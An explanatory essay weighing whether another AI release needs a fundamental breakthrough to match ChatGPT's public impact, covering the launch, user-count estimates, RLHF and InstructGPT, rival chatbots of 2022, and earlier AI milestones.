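# Is a fundamental breakthrough needed for another AI release with the public impact of ChatGPT?

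## What did ChatGPT change in 2022, and how can its public impact be measured?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The company OpenAI released it for free on 30 November 2022, and within weeks it changed what the public, companies and governments thought of artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI and its rivals have since released many stronger systems. Some researchers and commentators still think no release will have the same public impact until someone finds a fundamentally new method, because enlarging and gradually improving existing systems will not be enough. Judging that claim requires some idea of what ChatGPT's impact was, how large it was, and what would count as a new method.

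### Language models, training and scaling

ChatGPT runs on a language model, which is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters) that predicts the next piece of text. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might follow. To write an answer, the software picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and runs the model again. ChatGPT and most later language models use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

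Training comes in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, so that the model gives a higher probability to whatever actually came next. Researchers track progress by log-perplexity, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

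Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first piece of text, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one quarter would score log 4, or about 1.39, and one that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

A pretrained model continues text, so if someone types in a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then rank alternative answers from the model. OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings and used its scores as a reward signal for the first, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

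Scaling means using broadly the same method with a larger model, more training data or more computing power. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how far log-perplexity will fall as those quantities grow. A gain from scaling or from refining known methods is an incremental improvement, even when many such gains add up to a large one.

Capability is what a model can do when tested. Public impact is the change a release causes in use, attention, opinion and decisions outside the AI field. A model can become much more capable without the public noticing.

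### The launch

OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT. In its launch post, the company offered the program free during a "research preview", asked users to report faults, and conceded that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. The technology site VentureBeat described it that day as "another part of the GPT-3.5 series" of language models. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, the launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees missed it. Some of those who noticed bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

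Google responded to ChatGPT in December. According to a New York Times report relayed by 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, management had declared a "code red" and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was moving teams onto new AI products. Pichai later said the phrase was not his, but he did not deny that someone had used it (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder relayed a more concrete Bloomberg report that Google wanted, within months, to put generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in every service with more than a billion users.

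The alarm is striking because Google had invented the transformer and was widely seen as the leader in AI research (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). It also had its own chatbot. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have released it "maybe a few months down the line", but that it still had too many faults for a company in Google's position to release.

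In January 2023 Microsoft, which already backed OpenAI, announced a further investment of several billion dollars in cash and cloud computing (Hu, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters, 2023). The same month OpenAI was in talks over a share sale that would value it at about $29 billion, according to Bloomberg's *NYC Schools Ban ChatGPT, Citing Fears About Safety and Accuracy* (2023). ChatGPT's success seems to have caught China's large technology firms off guard, even though companies there had invested in AI for a decade, and Fortune (2023) described them rushing to catch up.

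ChatGPT posed a more immediate problem for schools because it could write a passable essay on most subjects. In early January 2023, New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reports that the department was concerned about harm to learning and the safety and accuracy of the content. Schools could request access to study the technology, and pupils could still use it on their phones at home.

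### Where the 100 million figure comes from

The most cited figure for ChatGPT, 100 million monthly users in two months, is an estimate by analysts at the investment bank UBS, not a number OpenAI announced. The analysts published it in a note in early February 2023, using data from the web traffic firm Similarweb. Hu reported that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly active users in January, with about 13 million visitors a day, and that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years.

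*ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) draws directly on the UBS note and gives a more exact figure of 123 million monthly unique visitors, up 116% from December. That implies 57 million visitors in December (123 / 2.16), which matches the figure that ITIF (2023), a technology policy institute, took from UBS. The figures therefore belong to one series of estimated website visitors, who are loosely called "users".

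Two people with knowledge of the figures gave the New York Times a lower count at the time, of more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Willison (2023) thought this much more reliable than the 100 million figure, because Similarweb infers traffic partly from data that browser extensions collect. Similarweb's daily figure was 13 million visitors. The gap between the daily figures is wider than the difference between five and 13 million, because the lower figure counts visits and one visitor can make several.

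Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) found that 14% of US adults had used it by the middle of March, which is about 36 million of roughly 260 million adults. That figure includes people who had tried it only once, so it is likely to be higher than the number who used it in a given month, and the survey came some weeks after the insiders spoke. Even so, a worldwide total of little more than 30 million in early February looks low. The true number for January probably lies between the two counts.

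OpenAI's own milestone came on 6 November 2023, when Altman announced 100 million weekly active users (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*). Anyone who uses a service in a given week also counts as a monthly user, so ChatGPT had certainly passed 100 million monthly users by then, about eleven months after launch. If the insiders' figure was right, nobody outside the company knows when in 2023 ChatGPT passed that mark, though it probably did so faster than TikTok, which took nine months.

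### Five measures of public impact

ChatGPT's impact is usually measured by how quickly people adopted it. It reached a million users in five days and somewhere between 30 and 123 million in two months. These counts don't distinguish people who tried it once from people who reorganized their work around it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) instead classified messages by topic, and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. User counts also depend on a product's existing distribution. ChatGPT had no large user base to draw on, while Meta's social network Threads could draw on people who already had Instagram accounts. Threads gained 100 million users in less than a week in 2023, but it did not prompt emergency meetings at rival companies or school boards.

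Search interest reflects curiosity, including that of people who never sign up. Its main source, Google Trends, does not publish search counts but scores interest relative to the busiest point in the chosen period, which is set at 100. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes the curves as a rise of "several orders of magnitude" over the year before, though a scale of 0 to 100 cannot show a rise that large well. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) found that ChatGPT drew over 90% of Google searches for major language models between June 2023 and June 2024. Google's tracking of ChatGPT as a software product began only in June 2023, so it does not cover the launch.

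Search counts are also hard to interpret because many people type a site's name into Google simply to get there. *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (2014) cites research that put such queries at over a quarter of the total, so a rise in searches for "ChatGPT" includes both curious newcomers and regular users opening the program. The link between searches and awareness is also poorly established. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) compared an index of US searches for 20 AI terms with the share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. It found a correlation of 0.57, but with only three points in time, which is almost no evidence either way.

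Unlike Google, Wikipedia publishes absolute numbers. Its article on ChatGPT had 49.5 million views in 2023, more than any other in English, according to Axios' *ChatGPT was Wikipedia's most viewed article of 2023* (2023). Fox Business' *ChatGPT's Wikipedia page looked at by internet users more than any other* (2023) reported that it beat the runner-up, the list of the year's deaths, by 6.8 million views, and that it had between 100,000 and 400,000 views on a typical day in the first half of the year. Page views are now less useful for comparisons, because the same amount of curiosity about a new release would produce fewer of them. By October 2025, human visits to Wikipedia were about 8% below the year before, according to Pew Research Center, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, blames generative AI and the summaries that search engines now display.

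The best evidence on news coverage again comes from Ryazanov and colleagues, who collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles covered the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and the monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a factor of 6.4. They report a tenfold rise in their abstract, but these averages do not support that figure. On most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the articles published after the launch mentioned ChatGPT.

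The tone of the coverage also changed. Two annotators read 200 sentences about danger from each period and marked those in which AI was the source of the danger. One marked 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other marked 31% and 67.5%. The sample excludes paywalled newspapers such as the New York Times, and it relies on Google Search, which may favour recent articles and so inflate the rise. Ryazanov and colleagues make no claim about causes, and ChatGPT cannot account for all 842 articles a month, because the later half-year also includes the March 2023 release of GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model.

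Surveys reach people who neither search nor read technology news. Pew surveyed 10,701 US adults from 13 to 19 March 2023, using a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Three and a half months after the launch, 58% had heard of ChatGPT, but only 18% had heard a lot about it and only 14% had used it. Awareness varied with education: about eight in ten people with a postgraduate degree had heard of it, compared with 41% of those with a high school education or less.

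Pew's sample covers one country and leaves out everyone under 18, which is a real gap because ChatGPT's first public controversy was about homework. Asking whether people have ever used ChatGPT also does not distinguish regular users from those who only tried it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts use at 44% of adults, but it worded the question differently from earlier years, so comparisons over time need care.

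Decisions by firms and governments are the strongest evidence of impact, because they cost money or bind people, but they are also the hardest to add up. A code red at Google, a multi-billion-dollar investment by Microsoft and a blocked website in New York's schools have no common unit. Much of what outsiders know about such decisions comes from unnamed sources. It is also hard to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI before the launch, and if Pichai's account is right, ChatGPT led Google to release a product it was already planning some months earlier. That is still a large effect in a fast-moving market, but it is smaller than popular accounts suggest.

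There is less early evidence of ChatGPT's effect on national governments than on companies. Ryazanov and colleagues found that executives, heads of government and lawmakers took up a larger share of AI coverage after the launch, but news coverage is much weaker evidence of an effect than legislation would be. The New York block is a firmer example of a public body changing its rules within weeks, though a city agency made that decision.

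ChatGPT was unusual because all five measures moved within about six months, for a product that almost nobody had heard of at the start. Threads beat it only on adoption. A fair comparison with later releases has to account for their different starting point. News sites that already run hundreds of AI articles a month have less room for a sixfold increase, and people who already use a chatbot cannot discover chatbots again. If these measures move less after a later release, the release may have had less impact, or ChatGPT may have already raised the baseline.

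### What counts as a fundamental breakthrough

A fundamental breakthrough is a new method that achieves what existing methods would not, even with more computing power and data. People disagree about how new a method must be to count, and whether a breakthrough is "needed" depends a good deal on the definition they use.

In the most demanding sense, a fundamental breakthrough is a new network architecture or a new principle for how networks learn. The transformer is the standard example. Such discoveries are rare, and anyone who says AI needs another one is claiming that current methods will stop producing advances.

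A new training recipe is a smaller change. The developer keeps the same network but finds a better way to train it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. This can be hard to distinguish from incremental improvement, because laboratories adjust their recipes constantly. The test in the definition helps separate the two. If a larger model trained with the old recipe would have achieved the same result, the new recipe saved money, and calling it a breakthrough would be an overstatement.

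A new product form, such as a free chat window for a language model, changes how people reach the model's abilities without changing the abilities themselves. On launch day, Altman argued that language would be the next best way to operate a computer until devices that read the brain directly arrive. His claim is about interfaces and doesn't depend on the underlying model being new. A product form hardly qualifies as a method under the strict definition, but many people who call ChatGPT a breakthrough are referring to its product form.

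How much of ChatGPT was new in each of these senses is fairly well documented. The lessons about what the next such release requires would be very different if ChatGPT's impact came from its 2017 architecture than if it came from the free chat page released in 2022.

### The claim in two premises

Talk of another "ChatGPT moment" usually runs two ideas together. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, irritated by headlines that promised such moments for robots, music and video, separated them: the phrase can mean an immense growth in popular interest, or a technical advance comparable to the one in language models. The claim that the next moment needs a breakthrough depends on a tight link between the two. Written out, it has this form:

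1. The capability premise: a release can have ChatGPT's public impact only if it brings a large jump in capability.
2. The breakthrough premise: only a fundamental breakthrough can bring a jump that large.

If both are true, the conclusion follows, but they are independent and need different evidence. The capability premise, which concerns the public, fails if a release can have that impact through price, design, timing or distribution even though the model is unremarkable. Comments from ChatGPT's own makers give some reason to doubt this premise. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought people would find ChatGPT "unimpressive", according to The Algorithmic Bridge, and four years later Altman called it a "bumbling preview" in a post reported by the Free Press Journal (2026). The breakthrough premise, which concerns the technology, fails if scaling and refinement can add up to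 a jump.

How large a jump in capability seems depends on which earlier model people compare the new one with. Engineers compare it with the previous model, which may be only a few months older, while members of the public compare it with whatever they last tried, which may be years older. A series of small improvements can therefore seem like one large jump to an ordinary user. Matching ChatGPT's public impact could then require a large jump in capability as users see it, but not a fundamental breakthrough.

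The argument works only if "breakthrough" means a new architecture, learning principle or training recipe. The capability premise requires a jump in what the model can do, and a new product form doesn't change that. Anyone who counts the chat window as the breakthrough behind ChatGPT has in effect given up the capability premise.

The conclusion could also be true for a reason not in either premise. Perhaps most people can be astonished only once by a machine that can hold a conversation. If so, bigger models would not repeat ChatGPT's public impact, as claimed, but a fundamental breakthrough might not repeat it either.

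## Did ChatGPT itself rest on a fundamental breakthrough?

OpenAI built ChatGPT from parts developed at very different times, and most were already in use before November 2022. These origins help show whether another release with similar impact needs a breakthrough, because if ChatGPT had needed a new method, the next such release might well need one too.

| Ingredient | Origin | Position just before ChatGPT |
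|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | The usual design for language models at many laboratories |
| Very large pretrained model | GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI sold access to developers |
| Pretraining on both text and code | GPT-3.5, early 2022 | OpenAI sold access to developers |
| RLHF | 2017, for simulated robots and Atari games | OpenAI had applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT |
| Extra training on dialogue | 2022 | OpenAI added it for ChatGPT |
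| Free chat window | 30 November 2022 | Others had tried public chatbots, without much success |

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI sold access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive a reply. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, an updated series, on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, according to AIwire (2022). A copy of OpenAI's model index on scuttle.klotz.me lists a code-completion model as the base for the series' text models.

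Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) predates ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper that describes InstructGPT, traces the method to 2017 research on robots and video games. By 2020, researchers had used it to train models to summarize text. Ouyang and colleagues describe their work as a direct application of RLHF to a much broader range of language tasks.

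### How RLHF works

RLHF has the best claim to be the new idea behind ChatGPT. Pretrained models tend to continue a request instead of answering it, and RLHF addresses this. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options.

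In the first step, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts (the requests that users type in). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Imitation shows the model what a good answer looks like, but it doesn't teach it which of two passable answers is better. The second step therefore collects comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine alternative answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts in all. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

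loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, r₂ is the score of the other one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference r₁ − r₂ into the probability that a person would choose the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The loss is therefore small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other.

The third step is reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. The language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody has written a model answer. The reward model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It maximizes, roughly:

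r − β × log(p_new / p_demo)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability the language model now gives to the answer, and p_demo is the probability the model from the first step gave to it. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that earlier model. Training needs this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training the language model too hard to raise the score will produce answers that score well but that people don't like. In its launch post, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to this effect and partly to the trainers' preference for long answers.

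The researchers also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into the third step, because RLHF alone made the model worse at several standard language tests.

### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Contractors judged the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Each model's score was how often the contractors preferred its answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. On this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the original GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger. When the contractors compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT directly with GPT-3, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

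Reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the gap. GPT-3 does better when the prompt starts with a few worked examples, and InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% against that version. Training on demonstrations improved the answers further. The full procedure still beat the demonstration-only model about 73% of the time, so the comparisons and reinforcement learning also contributed substantially.

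They were also cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, or less than 2% as much. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.)

The design could easily have favoured InstructGPT, since the prompts came from people using early versions of it and some of the raters had also supplied its training data. The researchers checked both problems with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and with new raters, and the results hardly changed. It is less clear how far the results apply to the general public. The raters were contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They were judging requests that other people had written, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

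People's preference for a model's answers also doesn't always show that the model is more capable. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a small amount of human feedback helped models follow ordinary instructions more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

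### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI released InstructGPT to developers in January 2022. It trained ChatGPT with the same method but changed the data. People wrote both sides of sample conversations with access to a model's suggestions, and OpenAI mixed in the older InstructGPT data after converting it into dialogue. The launch post illustrates the difference with a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI picked the example, but it does address a fault that Ouyang and colleagues had reported in InstructGPT, which sometimes answered as if a false premise were true.

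In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), four of the people who built ChatGPT described how it differed from earlier models. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, thought the conversational data had made a big difference, but he said the team had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said ChatGPT did not differ much from its predecessors on standard benchmarks, but was easier to use and better at inferring what people wanted. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team (which works on making models do what users intend), said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

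All four were surprised by the response. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Three months after the launch, Leike said the team still did not understand why it was so popular. Their accounts are fairly good evidence about how new the technology was, because people who build a successful product usually have more reason to exaggerate its novelty than to play it down.

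The chat format came partly from watching developers. According to Fast Company Middle East, Altman later wrote that developers had enjoyed talking to the models in the API's "playground", a web page for trying them out, and that this gave OpenAI the idea for a demonstration. In Inference by Sequoia's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*, he recalls that GPT-3 was "terrible at chat" but that people loved chatting with it anyway. These recollections may make the demand look more obvious than it was. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on prompts that came largely from the playground, and contractors classed only 8.4% of those prompts as chat.

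OpenAI could easily have released something else. According to Transcripts Wiki's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a volunteer team spent a couple of months on narrower prototypes, such as a meeting assistant and a coding tool, but testers kept using them for other things. Techyes (2024) describes a debate over narrowing the product, in which Schulman argued for keeping it broad. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. The team considered chatbots a backwater with no successful precedent.

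### The near-misses of 2022

Several other systems had some of ChatGPT's ingredients, but none had nearly as much public impact. Comparing them with ChatGPT is a rough way to find out which ingredients mattered.

ChatGPT's closest relatives were the GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to developers. They had the same underlying network as ChatGPT but no public chat page, and few people outside the industry noticed them. The earlier GPT-3 took about two years to reach a million users, according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022), while ChatGPT took five days. This is not a clean experiment, because OpenAI changed more than the interface and the price.

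Leike's remark about the API is accurate for the underlying network but less so for the post-training. According to a post by the data company Scale, quoted in VentureBeat, text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, and full RLHF came only with text-davinci-003. Developers had just two days with that model before ChatGPT appeared, because OpenAI announced it on the Monday of the same week. OpenAI had also long restricted open-ended chatbots on its API, so the fact that no developer built ChatGPT first is weak evidence that the public didn't want a chatbot.

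Meta, by contrast, released two systems to the public, but people could not rely on what they wrote. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from the summer of 2022, got bad press because its replies were sometimes incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*). Galactica, a language model for scientific work, followed in November. It produced plausible falsehoods and some offensive text, and Meta took down the public demo on 17 November after three days, according to VentureBeat. In a statement quoted by Vice, Meta said it had "paused" the demo and left the models available to researchers.

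BlenderBot 3 shows that a public chat window was not enough by itself. It is harder to be sure that RLHF was what Meta's systems lacked, because they differed from ChatGPT in many other ways, including their underlying models, their training data and what Meta promised users. Invented facts do more damage to a tool for scientists than to a general chatbot that its maker calls a research preview. ChatGPT also made things up, as OpenAI admitted on the first day. Carpenter's explanation is that ChatGPT had reached "a certain threshold of reliability". That seems right, and RLHF probably helped, since InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

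Google's chatbot LaMDA never had a comparable test because Google had not opened it to the public. According to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of an interview, Schulman said that LaMDA and its predecessor Meena played characters for fun and were less suited to practical work such as rewriting code. He was a competitor, but if he is right, LaMDA lacked broad usefulness as well as a public release. Analytics India Magazine claims that companies like Google had not considered turning such systems into products, but this is hard to reconcile with Pichai's later statement that Google would have released its chatbot within months.

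The near-misses suggest that ChatGPT needed both a reasonably reliable assistant and an easy way for the public to use it, since systems with only one of these had far less impact. They can't show how much of the reliability had to come from RLHF. To test that, OpenAI would have had to release GPT-3.5 without RLHF on a free chat page. Releasing InstructGPT on a free chat page in January 2022 would have been just as informative, because it would have shown whether ChatGPT's extra dialogue training mattered to the public.

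### Was anything in it a breakthrough?

The best-known case against calling ChatGPT a breakthrough came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In January 2023 he told a group of reporters and executives that it was well put together but "nothing revolutionary". He pointed out that Google had invented the transformer and that he had long argued for self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels (Slashdot, *ChatGPT 'Not Particularly Innovative' and 'Nothing Revolutionary', Says Meta's Chief AI Scientist*, 2023). He also did not think OpenAI was especially advanced compared with other laboratories (NYU Tandon, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*).

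LeCun was not a neutral observer, since he worked for a rival and had publicly defended Galactica when it was failing. But Carpenter reported that AI researchers generally agreed with his basic point. The Decoder noted that specialists had been less enthusiastic about ChatGPT than about GPT-3, probably because it put known methods behind a new interface. LeCun also predicted that OpenAI would soon face competition from companies with similar technology, and Google announced its chatbot Bard in early February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT's release. Announcing a chatbot is easier than building one as good as ChatGPT, but Google is unlikely to have moved that quickly if it had first needed to discover a new principle.

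LeCun was less convincing on RLHF. In a tweet quoted by Digital Trends (2023), he said it "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes" without fixing the underlying problem. That is fair as a scientific point, because ChatGPT continued to invent facts. But the most frequent mistakes largely determine whether a product is worth using for ordinary people. A chatbot that usually answers the question is much more useful to them than one that often replies with more questions, even if both get some facts wrong.

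The case for counting RLHF as a breakthrough in training recipe depends on whether greater scale would have done the same job. The InstructGPT experiment came close to settling this. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. An even larger model might still have learned to follow instructions without human feedback, but at the sizes OpenAI tested, scale was a very poor substitute.

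One objection is that RLHF only brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt closed part of the gap with models trained using RLHF, and Schulman said ChatGPT's benchmark scores were much like those of its predecessors. Whether RLHF's effect counts as a gain in capability depends on how one tests the model. A skilled prompt writer would see a modest improvement, but someone who typed in a plain question, as nearly everyone who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks did, would see the model do things it could not do before.

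Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025) lists RLHF among four breakthroughs in the history of language models, alongside deep neural networks, transformers and reasoning models, but argues that the mechanisms behind all four existed by the 1990s. In its view, what was new about RLHF was its source of data, people's judgements of which text is good. The article dates RLHF to the InstructGPT paper, about five years too late, but its main argument doesn't depend on the date. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the chatbot era to a combination of developments, including scale and post-training, rather than to any one release.

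RLHF seems to be a breakthrough in the limited sense that this training method achieved what making models larger had not. But researchers had developed it years before ChatGPT, and OpenAI had shown by early 2022 that it worked for general instructions. In November, OpenAI added conversational training data and a free web page where anyone could use the resulting model.

### What this means for the breakthrough premise

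If the premise means that the release must introduce a new idea, ChatGPT is a counterexample. The public reacted within days to methods that specialists had known about for months or years.

A weaker version of the premise holds, since ChatGPT's impact depended on ideas that were fairly recent, though no longer new. Without the transformer, GPT-3 would not have existed, and a free chat page for the 2020 version of GPT-3 would have given many people who asked for a story more story assignments instead. Someone who thinks AI needs another breakthrough could accept all the facts about the launch and still argue that OpenAI was using up what earlier breakthroughs had made possible, so new ones are now needed.

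In 2022, AI companies had an unusually large stock of abilities that worked well but that most people had not seen. Most people had never used a large language model, and two years of progress had reached developers but not the public. A company could match ChatGPT's impact without a new method if it again had such abilities to release. This becomes harder if companies offer each improvement to the public as soon as it is ready.

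## How have AI breakthroughs come about, and how long did they take to reach the public?

ChatGPT introduced the public to methods that researchers had been working on for about five years. Earlier ideas in AI often took much longer to reach the public. The table gives three dates for each main step: when the idea first appeared, when it first clearly worked on a large problem, and when people outside the field noticed it. Lags are differences between calendar years, except where they are less than a year.

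| Step | Idea appeared | Worked at scale | Public noticed | Idea to scale | Scale to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1957 | 2012, inside deep networks | 1958 | 55 years | Public noticed 54 years too early |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 2012 (AlexNet) | 2016 (AlphaGo) | 42 years | 4 years |
| Deep convolutional networks | 1980 | 2012 (AlexNet) | 2016 (AlphaGo) | 32 years | 4 years |
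| Transformer | 2017 | 2018 (BERT and GPT) | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 1 year | 4 years |
| Large-scale pretraining | 2015 | 2020 (GPT-3) | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 5 years | 2 years |
| RLHF | 2017 | January 2022 (InstructGPT) | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 5 years | 10 months |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | September 2024 (OpenAI's o1) | January 2025 (DeepSeek's R1) | 2 years | 4 months |

A perceptron is a simple artificial neuron that weighs its inputs and corrects the weights after each mistake. Backpropagation extends this learning to networks with many layers by working backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. AlexNet combined all three and won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012.

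Several of the dates are debatable. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the general form of backpropagation in 1970, but most researchers learned of it from a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Counting from 1986 would shorten the lag from 42 years to 26. The dates of public notice are even less certain, because nobody surveyed the public about backpropagation, and newspapers covered GPT-3 in 2020, though few readers could try it.

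People often used a new method before they had heard of it. Google built deep networks into Android's speech recognition in 2012, and in 2019 it began using BERT, a transformer it had developed the year before, in its search engine. Neither change drew much attention outside the industry.

Both kinds of lag became shorter, but seven steps are too few to establish a trend, and three of them (the transformer, large-scale pretraining and RLHF) reached the public on the same day. These three had separate origins, but most people first encountered them together in ChatGPT.

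### The perceptron and the two AI winters

The perceptron drew public excitement before it could do much. Frank Rosenblatt described the device in 1957, and the US Navy, which funded his work, demonstrated it to reporters in July 1958. After fifty attempts, a computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine's successors to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

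In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of perceptrons cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Machine translation had also disappointed its sponsors, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for Britain's science funding council. British and American funders cut their support, and the period that followed, from about 1974 to 1980, is called the first AI winter.

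The second AI winter lasted from about 1987 to 1993. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, but the rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987.

Willison (2024), in *24th May 2024*, summarizes the programmer Glyph's view that every AI boom since the 1960s has followed the same cycle. Researchers name a new mechanism, outsiders promote it as the path to true AI, and once that hope fades, practitioners quietly keep the useful parts. Both AI winters fit this description fairly well. The perceptron also shows that a technology can cause a large public reaction without being very capable, although a reaction to promises alone is unlikely to last.

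### Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo

Three later machines performed as promised in front of huge audiences, but the public had little use for them afterwards. One was IBM's Deep Blue, which used special hardware and a very deep search through possible moves to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM then retired the machine.

In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then tried to turn it into a medical adviser. A cancer centre in Houston shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business.

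AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Yuksel and Yilmazer (2025), in *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure*, describe how it worked. One network proposed promising moves, another estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and a search program used both networks to explore possible sequences of moves. After learning from expert games, AlphaGo played millions of games against itself, which gave it an almost unlimited supply of training data.

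AlphaGo had the most lasting effects of the three. The Chinese government published a national AI plan the following year, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". But the public could only watch AlphaGo, and few people needed a superhuman Go player. People could use ChatGPT for their own homework or emails the day it was released.

These cases weaken the idea that a jump in capability is enough for an impact like ChatGPT's. They don't test the capability premise, which is that such a jump is necessary.

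### Steady gains

Researchers disagree about how the advances in the table came about. Some credit rare conceptual leaps, each followed by years of refinement. Others credit old ideas that became useful once there was enough data and computing power, or a long accumulation of small gains. The premise that another release with ChatGPT's impact needs a fundamental breakthrough is most plausible if conceptual leaps produced most of the progress.

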